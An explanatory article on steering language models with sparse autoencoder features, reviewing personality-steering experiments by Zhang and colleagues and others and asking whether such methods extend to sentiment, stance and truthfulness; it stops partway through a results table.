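# Steering sentiment, stance and truthfulness in language models with sparse autoencoder features

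## How a sparse autoencoder is used to steer a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal activity of a larger one into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in code or sarcastic praise. Researchers can turn a feature up or down while a language model generates text and see how the text changes. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activity during generation without changing its weights.

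*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed SAEs as a way to recover the separate concepts that a network packs together. A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, and used those features to steer it. Training an SAE on a large model is expensive, so much of the later work uses SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

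*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, January 2026) describes steering personality traits with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and states that its method extends to sentiment, stance and factuality. SAEs are not trained to steer models, so judging that claim requires some knowledge of what they are trained to do.

### What the autoencoder takes apart

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The bar closes at 4", an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the vector at "bar" cannot reflect which kind of bar it is, because the clue comes later. An attribute of a whole sentence, such as its tone, may therefore appear in the vectors at some tokens but not others.

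Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

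A neuron with mixed meanings can be useful even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. Their model has one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three options for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

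An SAE tries to recover the underlying directions. Let **x** be the activation vector at one token, with D entries, and let F be the number of features, usually far larger than D. The encoder computes how active feature i is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of D weights, bᵢ is a single number (the bias), and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

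$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, **b** is a constant vector, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to make the following quantity small on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

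The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. The penalty includes the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ to compensate. Gemma Scope uses a variant that sets each feature to zero below a threshold and penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

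On Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 SAE features were active per token, and the SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

Training a sparse autoencoder rewards directions that describe the model's activity compactly, but the loss does not measure how those directions affect the text the model writes next. Only an experiment can show whether pushing the activity along a direction changes the text, and whether the change matches the direction's description.

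### Clamping a feature and adding its direction

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping. At every token they run the encoder, overwrite the activation of one feature with a chosen value c, decode, and add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vector. Since every other feature and the unreconstructed part stay as they were, the whole operation comes down to

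$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Zhang and colleagues use a shorter route. They add a fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

where mᵢ is the highest activation of the feature seen during training and α is the steering coefficient, positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it. They can compute this vector once in advance, and the SAE need not run during generation at all.

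A made-up example with three dimensions and four features shows how the two compare. The activation is **x** = (1, 2, 0.5), and **b** is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise | (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| film | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| past tense | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| complaint | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

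Only "praise" and "film" are active, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 2, 0) and the unreconstructed remainder is (0.5, 0, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.75, made up of 0.5 for the reconstruction error and 0.25 for the penalty on the activations. Suppose the highest activation of "praise" in training was 3 and the steering value is twice that, 6. Clamping "praise" to 6 gives (6, 2, 0) from the decoder and (6.5, 2, 0.5) once the remainder is added back. Adding 2 × 3 × (1, 0, 0) to the original vector instead gives (7, 2, 0.5). The results differ by 0.5 because clamping replaces the original activation of "praise", while adding keeps it, so the two methods give the same result at a token where the feature is inactive.

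The encoder never produces a negative activation, but a feature can still be clamped to a negative value. Setting "praise" to −6 gives (−5.5, 2, 0.5), and from that vector the encoder would compute an activation of 3.7 for "complaint", because the two directions overlap in this example. A real feature may have no such opposite, and weakening praise would then produce something other than complaint.

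In practice, researchers clamp features to values well outside their normal range. Templeton and colleagues usually worked between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and suspected that they needed such values because related features normally fire together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Clamping a feature for errors in code to 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. At −5 times the maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that one feature can work in both directions but not how often this happens.

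Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared directly, because some are raw activation values and others are multipliers, and the models differ. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamp features to raw activation values of 10 and 12, while Jørgensen and Hansen try raw values from 100 to 575 on another model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a multiple of the strongest feature's activation on the prompt. Their formula also passes on the decoder's output without adding back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

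### Finding a feature from opposed texts

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of features, so the researcher must first find which one to adjust. Contrastive identification does this by comparing pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute to be steered. For sentiment, a pair could be the film reviews "The acting was superb and I left the cinema delighted" and "The acting was dreadful and I left the cinema annoyed." The researcher runs both through the model, encodes the activation at every token with the autoencoder, and records each feature's highest value in each review. The researcher discards features that are active in both, such as one for cinemas, and keeps those active only in the first as candidates for favourable sentiment.

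One pair cannot separate favourable sentiment from the word "superb". That takes many pairs with varied wording, over which Zhang and colleagues compute, for each feature, the difference between the share of positive texts and the share of negative texts on which it is active:

$$\Delta_i = |P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{positive}) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{negative})|$$

Features with a large difference go on to the next stage if they are active often enough on at least one side. But the comparison also picks up any other consistent difference between the two sides. If the favourable reviews are all longer, a feature for length will look like a feature for sentiment.

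Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Zhang and colleagues credit to Rimsky and colleagues (2024), uses the same kind of pairs but no SAE. It subtracts the average activation over the negative texts from the average over the positive ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. In the three-dimensional example, averages of (2, 2, 1) for the positive texts and (−1, 2, 0.5) for the negative ones would give the vector (3, 0, 0.5). The film coordinate cancels, but the 0.5 remains because the favourable reviews happened to use the past tense more. Steering with the single "praise" direction leaves out this incidental difference in tense, but also any part of the sentiment that lies along other features, which CAA would keep. It is therefore not obvious in advance which method should work better.

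Templeton and colleagues informally compared feature steering with difference vectors of this kind, built from one or two examples on each side. The vector steered about as well as the feature for two of the seven concepts tested, and only the feature was useful for the other five. But they had chosen these concepts because feature steering already worked on them, and they expected that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

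Contrastive identification is limited even when the pairs are good, because a large Δᵢ is evidence about which texts activate a feature, while steering needs a feature that changes the model's output. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which recognisably affect the text it produces. One of their input features, in an early layer of Gemma 2, activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it much more made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer had no detectable connection to the word "hair" in the input, but amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The features they sampled rarely played both roles.

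A sentiment feature could fail in the same way. If it activates just after praise, strengthening it may make the model continue as reviewers often do at that point, with "but" and a criticism.

Zhang and colleagues found that a feature can distinguish between texts well and still have little effect when used for steering. One feature was active on 88.4% of texts describing conscientious behaviour and 9.6% of texts describing the opposite, yet the model gave nearly the same calm, careful answer at coefficients from −5 to +5. The unsteered answer was already conscientious, which left little room for steering to increase the trait, but steering did not reduce it either. Their procedure therefore steers with each candidate feature and checks the output before accepting it.

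Researchers have not settled why some well-labelled features do nothing when steered. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 release from an interpretability company, reports that some features were easy to steer with while others that looked much the same had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectures that a concept may be spread over several layers, so that an SAE at one layer catches only part of it and later layers supply the rest unchanged. It also found near-duplicate features that fire on similar inputs. Strengthening one feature in a group normally worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required setting several to negative values together. A feature used to make text both more and less favourable will therefore probably behave differently in the two directions.

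### Sentiment, stance and truthfulness

Sentiment is the favourable or unfavourable feeling that a text expresses: "The soup was wonderful." Stance is the position a text takes for or against a stated target, such as a policy: "The council should ban cars from the centre." Truthfulness is a matter of whether what a text asserts is true: "Canberra is the capital of Australia." (Zhang and colleagues' word "factuality" covers the same ground.)

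Sentiment, stance and truthfulness all have opposites, which contrastive identification needs, but the opposites differ in kind. Sentiment is mostly evident from the wording. Sarcasm is the familiar exception, and Templeton and colleagues found a separate feature for insincere praise.

Identifying a text's stance requires knowing its target. "Traffic is ruining the centre" and "The car ban is ruining the centre" are equally negative, but their writers are on opposite sides of the debate over the car ban. If supporters always sound cheerful in the pairs of texts used to find a stance feature, the search would therefore find a sentiment feature instead. Templeton and colleagues also list a feature for text expressing an opinion or stance on a topic. Going by that description, it activates when a text takes a position, so turning it up might well make a model more opinionated without moving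 it to either side. The same list has separate features for criticism of left-wing and of right-wing politics, which are closer to what steering a stance would require.

Truth depends on the world as well as the text. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has the same grammar, tone and topic as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but it is false. A direction in the residual stream can at best track what the model has learned about Australia's capital, and if the model never learned that fact, no steering coefficient will supply it. Truth and falsehood are also asymmetric, since the question has one true answer and any number of false ones. These are reasons to expect truthfulness to be the hardest of the three to steer and sentiment the easiest, but they are not empirical evidence. A model might well have a usable representation of truth for facts it saw often in training.

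Honesty, unlike truthfulness, means saying what one believes to be true. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong when they say so, and would be dishonest if they answered "Canberra" to mislead, even though that answer is correct. A test that scores answers against the facts measures truthfulness. Measuring honesty also requires evidence of what the model internally treats as true, which a benchmark score does not provide.

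Feature labels make it easy to confuse a feature that represents the topic of truth with one that controls whether a model tells the truth. Templeton and colleagues list one feature for people pretending or lying about what they have done, and another for concepts related to truth, facts and democratic institutions. Both labels describe subject matter. Turning up the second feature might make a model talk a great deal about the value of facts without making its statements more accurate. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

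## The personality experiment and its claim to extend to other attributes

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. They could search every layer of the model for features because public SAEs exist for the residual stream at each one.

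### From 500 pairs of sentences to one feature

For the search, Zhang and colleagues needed texts that show a trait and matching texts that show its opposite. They started from a published list of 100 kinds of everyday situation and had Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, pick out those in which each trait would show. Three experts then assigned each situation to one of the trait's six facets (narrower traits, such as dutifulness within conscientiousness), and Zhang and colleagues kept the situations on which at least two experts agreed. For each remaining situation, Qwen3 wrote pairs of first-person sentences with the same opening and opposite reactions. In one pair on dutifulness, the boss is counting on the speaker to finish a project by the end of the day. The speaker organises the work to meet the deadline in one sentence and procrastinates in the other. There were 500 pairs for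 each trait, 2,500 in all.

A feature counts as active on a sentence if its max-pooled activation is above zero, meaning that it activates on at least one token. Zhang and colleagues compared 500 high-trait sentences with 500 low-trait ones. To pass their filter, a feature had to be active on more than 20% of the sentences in at least one set, and the number of sentences on which it was active had to differ by more than 80 between the sets. This filter is lenient, because a feature active on 300 sentences of one kind and 200 of the other would pass.

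A feature could pass because it responds to Qwen3's wording rather than to the trait. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a sibling version of Qwen3 reword every pair, and all five features they later studied passed again. The Conscientiousness feature was active on 349 of the reworded high-trait sentences and 20 of the low-trait ones. The Openness feature only just passed, as it was active on 208 and 113 respectively. Rewording guards against reliance on particular words, but less well against reliance on stylistic habits that the two versions of Qwen3 share.

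The features also differ in where they fire. The Agreeableness feature is often strongest on words such as "gently" and "empathy", so it may partly track words associated with kindness. The Conscientiousness feature fires almost entirely on full stops, where the vector can reflect the whole preceding sentence. It may be responding to that sentence rather than to the punctuation, since it is mostly inactive on the low-trait sentences, which presumably end in full stops too.

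Zhang and colleagues then tested how the features that passed both thresholds affected the model's writing. For each feature, the model answered six open questions, one per facet, such as "how would you behave in a situation where minor details are important?", with steering coefficients from −5 to +5. The researchers kept a feature if the answers stayed coherent and moved from one pole of the trait to the other.

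In three of their worked examples, the gap in a feature's activity between high-trait and low-trait sentences was a poor predictor of how much steering with it changed the text. The Conscientiousness feature that barely changed the text had a gap of 79 percentage points. An Openness feature with the same gap (97.6% against 18.2%) made answers about art and music only slightly more effusive. An Extraversion feature had the smallest gap of the three (93.4% against 25.8%) but by far the largest effect, changing the answer from "kind and respectful" at −5 to lively and full of energy at +5.

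With hundreds of candidate features to assess, Zhang and colleagues wanted to use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, to read these answers. They compared Qwen3 with a panel of three psychologists on 723 candidate features. The psychologists judged separately and then discussed and settled their disagreements. Even before discussion they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

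| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen3 rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen3 found 75% of the valid features (103 of 138), the figure Zhang and colleagues stress. But only 36% of the features it kept were valid (103 of 286), although its instructions were to reject a feature when unsure. Its verdicts matched the psychologists' on 70% of candidates, whereas rejecting every candidate would have matched them on 81%.

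In the final procedure, a psychologist reviewed Qwen3's labels and referred doubtful cases to a panel of three, so the personality results do not depend on the LLM judge alone. Anyone who applied the method to a new attribute without psychologists would, at the same error rates, accept nearly two bad features for every good one. The psychologists rejected four out of five candidates, so the Conscientiousness feature that had no effect was fairly typical.

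### What the personality questionnaire measured

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues chose one feature per trait and gave the steered model a multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) describe TRAIT in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They took 71 items from questionnaires for humans and used GPT-4 to help expand them into 8,000 concrete situations covering the Big Five and three darker traits. In one Extraversion item, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit an extravert (keep the social walks, or invite a friend to a class) and two suit an introvert. Two psychology professionals reviewed a sample of 200 items and distinguished the high-trait options from the low-trait ones with 97.5% accuracy.

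The trait score is the percentage of valid answers that pick a high-trait option. An answer is invalid if the model ignores the instructions or produces nonsense. Zhang and colleagues compared their SAE features with contrastive activation addition (CAA) and with a prompting method labelled P². The appendix gives these figures, all in per cent:

| Trait | Unsteered score | SAE score, +5 / −5 | SAE valid answers | CAA score, +2 / −2 | CAA valid answers | Prompt score, high / low |
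|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 96.1 / 98.5 | 71.5 / 76.3 | 93.0 / 80.0 | 86.1 / 82.2 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 98.5 / 97.2 | 29.5 / 14.3 | 92.4 / 86.2 | 57.2 / 21.5 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 96.1 / 94.4 | 92.9 / 12.7 | 14.1 / 28.3 | 22.1 / 12.6 |
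| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 95.1 / 94.7 | 61.4 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 97.1 | 61.6 / 40.3 |

SAE steering moved every score up at +5 and down at −5, and it cost almost nothing in valid answers, since the unsteered model itself gave between 96% and 98%. For Extraversion and Neuroticism the upward shifts are large, at 21 and 23 points. For Openness there is hardly a result at all. TRAIT has an average of 1,000 items per trait, and with that many questions a score near one half has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so a rise of 2.2 and a fall of 0.5 mean little. (TRAIT answers are also somewhat fickle. Lee and colleagues found, averaging over eight models, that swapping the order of the options changed about a third of the answers on Big Five items.)

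Even the clear shifts fall well short of switching a trait on or off. At −5 on Conscientiousness the model still picked the conscientious option 83% of the time, and at +5 on Neuroticism it picked the neurotic one less than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is more stable and flexible than CAA. CAA did fail badly on some traits. It lowered Conscientiousness and Extraversion whichever sign they used, and on Neuroticism it wrecked the model, which in one case repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck in this situation. The striking score of 92.9% comes from the 14% of answers that were still valid. (The main text also puts the loss of answers at about 20% for both Conscientiousness and Extraversion. In the appendix only one of the four settings lost that many, and the others lost between 7% and 14%.)

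But the comparison did not match the two methods for strength. The SAE coefficient multiplies a feature's highest recorded activation, while the CAA coefficient multiplies a difference between two averages, so comparing their values of 5 and 2 doesn't show which method pushed harder. Zhang and colleagues chose 5 after trials that looked for a strong shift with little damage, but took 2 from earlier work with CAA. They also added each CAA vector at the layer of the chosen SAE feature, which may not be the best layer for CAA. The model that could only repeat itself under CAA had most likely been pushed too hard, and a smaller coefficient might have raised Neuroticism without the collapse. On Agreeableness and Openness, where CAA left the model's answers intact, it separated the two poles by 39 and 26 points respectively, compared with 16 and 3 for the SAE features.

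### Other attempts to steer the same traits

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, June 2026) also steered the Big Five in the same model, but used a different SAE, trained only on layer 19, and combined many features where Zhang and colleagues had used one. Courtis and Hu had the model write 12,000 Facebook-style status updates under prompts that set each trait on a nine-point scale. They contrasted updates at levels 7 to 9 with those at levels 1 to 3 and ranked the features by the difference. To steer the model, they added the features that marked the trait and subtracted those that marked its opposite. They chose the number of features and the steering strength with a grid search that rewarded text resembling reference passages for the trait and penalised any loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

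Courtis and Hu then showed judges pairs of journal entries, one steered and one not, and asked which displayed more of the trait. They counted a pair as correct when judges picked the steered entry more than 80% of the time.

| Trait | Correct, LLM judges | Correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
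| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Openness ranks last in both studies. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models may already be so open that a further increase is hard to notice. The questionnaire scores from Zhang and colleagues are evidence against this explanation. Without steering, the same model chose the open option only 52% of the time, and both prompting and CAA substantially raised and lowered that figure. The problem seems to be the SAE features tried so far for Openness rather than the model.

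Steering conscientiousness gave very different results in the two studies. It was the easiest trait to detect in Courtis and Hu's journal entries, but it moved by only about 4 points each way on the questionnaire. Courtis and Hu used 39 features for it (18 strengthened and 21 weakened) instead of one. A free-form journal entry also gives a steered model room to show the trait, and theirs wrote enthusiastically about spreadsheets. On the questionnaire, the unsteered model already scored 87%, so its score had little room to rise. The size of a steering effect therefore depends a good deal on the number of features and on the test, even when the model and the trait stay the same.

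Both studies ran into limits on how strongly they could steer a model. In Courtis and Hu's example on Neuroticism, the steered text stayed readable at strengths of 10 and 20 but broke into disconnected fragments at 30. Courtis and Hu did not measure how steering one trait affected the other four, and they found no satisfactory way to compare their steered text with text from a model told to adopt the trait.

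An experiment without SAEs gave less encouraging results than the journal entries did. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used regression on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 406 fictional characters to derive a direction for each Big Five trait. When the model had to choose the five of ten statements that fitted it, steering along the Extraversion direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. In open-ended answers they saw little effect. Adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt cancelled the effect of steering, and the model stayed extraverted at every coefficient they tried. Their method and model differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a measure of how a model will write or how well steering will work against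 a contrary prompt.

### Functional faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues use the term "functional faithfulness" for an effect in which changing one feature shifts many aspects of the model's language coherently and predictably, all in keeping with the target attribute. They argue that if a feature really represents conscientiousness, strengthening it should change both the model's answers on a personality test and its performance on tasks where conscientious people do better or worse.

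Their evidence comes from *SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of social intelligence. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories for it, which yielded 2,493 multiple-choice questions covering 32 interpersonal abilities. Each question presents a scene, describes an ability such as anger management, and offers several plausible lines of dialogue, only one of which displays that ability. This tests whether a model can recognise a skilled response, so a low score on anger management does not mean that the model got angry.

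Some results fit the psychology well. Strengthening the Conscientiousness feature raised ethical competence from 46% to 62% and responsibility management from 57% to 62%, while weakening it cut teamwork from 61% to 43%. Strengthening Extraversion raised expressive skill from 45% to 52% and lowered goal regulation from 39% to 29%.

Other claims don't match the results in the appendix. Zhang and colleagues write that higher Agreeableness improves anger management and ethical competence, but at +5 both scores equal the unsteered ones, and the only change is a drop at −5. They describe creative skill as the most notable gain from higher Openness, but it stays at 63.3%. They also write that higher Neuroticism reduces anger management and organisational skill, among other declines, but neither score changes. Conversational skill falls from 59% to 54% with higher Extraversion, although one might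 expect it to rise.

These percentages also appear to be based on few questions. Every score for organisational skill is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that it was tested with only 11 questions. Weakening Neuroticism raised that score from 55% to 82%, which would then be three more correct answers. For each trait, the tables show only the 10 to 16 abilities, out of 32, that were picked out as characteristic, and a reader who knows the psychological literature can find a rationale for most patterns after the fact. A stronger test would have fixed the predictions in advance and scored all 32 abilities.

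The Conscientiousness results could also occur if the feature made the model slightly better or worse at multiple-choice questions in general. All eleven abilities in that table fall at −5 and rise at +5, including trust and optimism, which have no special link to conscientiousness. Zhang and colleagues compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, not with a model pushed equally hard along a random direction, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

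Functional faithfulness may not always be desirable. A developer who uses this Extraversion feature to make an assistant livelier also lowers its ethical competence score from 46% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs and call for careful evaluation. A cluster of related changes helps personality researchers confirm that they have found a trait, but changes this broad would often be a defect when steering sentiment, since someone who asks for a warmer restaurant review isn't asking for different facts about the food.

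### The step to sentiment, stance and truthfulness

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues state that the framework generalises strongly and "can be readily extended" to values, sentiment, stance and factuality. In the limitations section, however, they say that the study focused exclusively on personality traits, list factuality among the attributes it did not cover, and leave the question of how far the method generalises to future work. The limitations section reflects the evidence better, because the paper contains no experiment on sentiment, stance towards a policy, or truthfulness. Five months later, Courtis and Hu also left the question of how their own method interacts with factuality to later research.

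The only extension Zhang and colleagues tried was a pilot on individualism and collectivism. They took 16 claims from a psychological scale and used Qwen3 to generate 20 scenarios for each, for a total of 320 contrasting pairs. After the same kind of search and a check on a single question, they show excerpts for two features. Without steering, the model's answer to a question about independence and interdependence was that both are crucial but interdependence is preferable. At a coefficient of +20, the answer was that independence is more important. At −20, the answer was again in favor of interdependence, but with less hedging.

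This is the closest the paper comes to stance, and the reversal at +20 is a real change of position. But 20 is four times the largest coefficient in the personality experiment, and without a count of valid answers, the pilot does not show how such strong steering affects the rest of the model's output. It also has no success rate, so the excerpts show that a reversal can happen but not how often. Only one of the two steering directions changed the model's conclusion, because the unsteered model already favoured interdependence.

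Steering would be harder to evaluate for truthfulness than for personality. TRAIT has no wrong answers, and its score measures only which way the model leans, such as towards introversion or extraversion. A test of truthfulness does have right answers, so any damage that steering does to the model's general ability will lower the score, even if the feature has nothing to do with truth. Steering towards falsehood could therefore appear to work when the model has only become worse at answering questions, so a gain in true answers would be much more convincing evidence than a loss.

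## One method tested on sentiment, political polarity and truthfulness

He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, had already tried something close to the extension that Zhang and colleagues claim. They used SAE features to steer three open models on film reviews, political statements and factual questions. Their method, "SAE supervised steering vectors", starts by contrasting opposite texts, as Zhang and colleagues do, but then also trains the steering vector. Its successes are therefore evidence of how well SAE features work with training, and do not show how well the contrast alone would work.

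### How SAE-SSV builds a steering vector

The method needs texts labelled with one side of an attribute or the other, such as positive and negative film reviews. He and colleagues run each text through the language model, encode its activations with a public SAE (about 16,000 features for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama), and give every feature a score called the F-statistic:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{variance between the two sets}}{\text{variance within each set}}$$

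A feature has a high F-statistic if its average activation differs a lot between the sets and its activation varies little within each set. Zhang and colleagues counted only how often a feature was active, while the F-statistic also reflects how strongly it was active. For example, a feature with an activation near 4 in every negative review and near 2 in every positive one is active equally often in both sets, but its F-statistic would be very high. He and colleagues keep the 128 features with the highest F-statistics.

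They then train 50 linear classifiers, each on a random part of the data, to tell the two sets apart using those 128 features. Each classifier gives every feature a weight, and they rank the features by average weight. To decide how many features to use, He and colleagues cut the ranked list to different lengths and keep the shortest list that gives the best separation between positive and negative texts.

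They also report that the 128 features stayed the same whether they trained one classifier or 50, and take this as a sign that the features capture the concept. But the F-statistic selects the 128 features before the classifiers are used, so the number of classifiers could not have changed the set. Extra classifiers only make the ranking within the set more stable.

The steering vector **v** starts as the difference between the average feature activations of the positive texts, **μ**⁺, and those of the negative texts, **μ**⁻. He and colleagues set every entry outside the selected features to zero and scale the resulting vector to length 1. So far, the method is contrastive identification with many features at once, much like CAA on a short list of features.

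Training comes next. For a negative text with feature activations **z**, He and colleagues add **v**, decode the sum and put the result back into the language model. Over 100 steps they adjust **v** to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{v}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^+\|^2 - \|\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{v}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^-\|^2 + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{LM}} + 0.01\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$$

The first two terms reward moving towards the positive average and away from the negative one. L_LM is a language-model loss meant to penalise degraded text. The last term penalises large weights so that the vector uses only a few features.

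The distance terms are simpler than they look. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$-2\,(\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{v})\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}^+-\boldsymbol{\mu}^-) + \|\boldsymbol{\mu}^+\|^2 - \|\boldsymbol{\mu}^-\|^2$$

Because the squares of **v** cancel, this part of the loss falls without limit as the vector grows longer in its initial direction, and it has no minimum at the positive average. The penalty on large weights only weakly limits this growth, so the language-model loss must keep the vector at a usable size.

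### The texts and the judge

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the sentiment dataset of 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built the political polarity and truthfulness datasets for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, to find out whether training a model to prefer true statements also gives it a political lean.

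The political dataset, TwinViews-13k, has 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them under instructions to keep the two sides as similar as possible in style and length. The pairs suit a contrastive search because differences in topic and length mostly cancel. However, the dataset represents politics as a single left-right line, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of what counts as political is centred on the United States.

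TruthGen, the factual dataset, is less well matched. It has 4,000 true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote to be as obvious as possible. Fulay and colleagues paired them at random, so a true statement about fruit may appear alongside a false one about planets. They also trained reward models, which score texts, on TruthGen and three other sets of true and false statements. The models preferred left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. For TruthGen, a simple model that only counts short sequences of words showed the same lean, so Fulay and colleagues suspect that TruthGen's true and false statements differ in style. A search for truth features in the dataset could pick up the same differences.

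GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the reviews, also served as the LLM judge. It counted a sentiment output as a success only if the text was clearly positive, stayed on the subject of the original review and did more than repeat a phrase. The political test had the same conditions, except that the text had to be clearly right-leaning rather than positive. These conditions are sensible and keep gibberish from counting as a success, but GPT-4o-mini may favour outputs in its own style.

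He and colleagues list "limited human evaluation" as a limitation, but their appendix describes only the automatic scoring and gives no human ratings. Recognising a favourable film review is much easier than recognising a personality feature, the task on which Zhang and colleagues' judge did poorly. But a sample checked by people would have been useful for political positions and factual errors.

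### Success rates

He and colleagues compared SAE-SSV with four methods that use no SAE: CAA, inference-time intervention (ITI), RePe and Top PC. ITI shifts the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, along directions that a linear classifier finds. RePe and Top PC use principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The table gives success rates in per cent.

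| Task | Model | CAA | ITI | RePe | Top PC | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 41.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 63.2 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 2 2B | 39.6 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 2 9B | 42.3 | 41.2 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 48.5 |
| Politics | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 45.2 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 60.5 |
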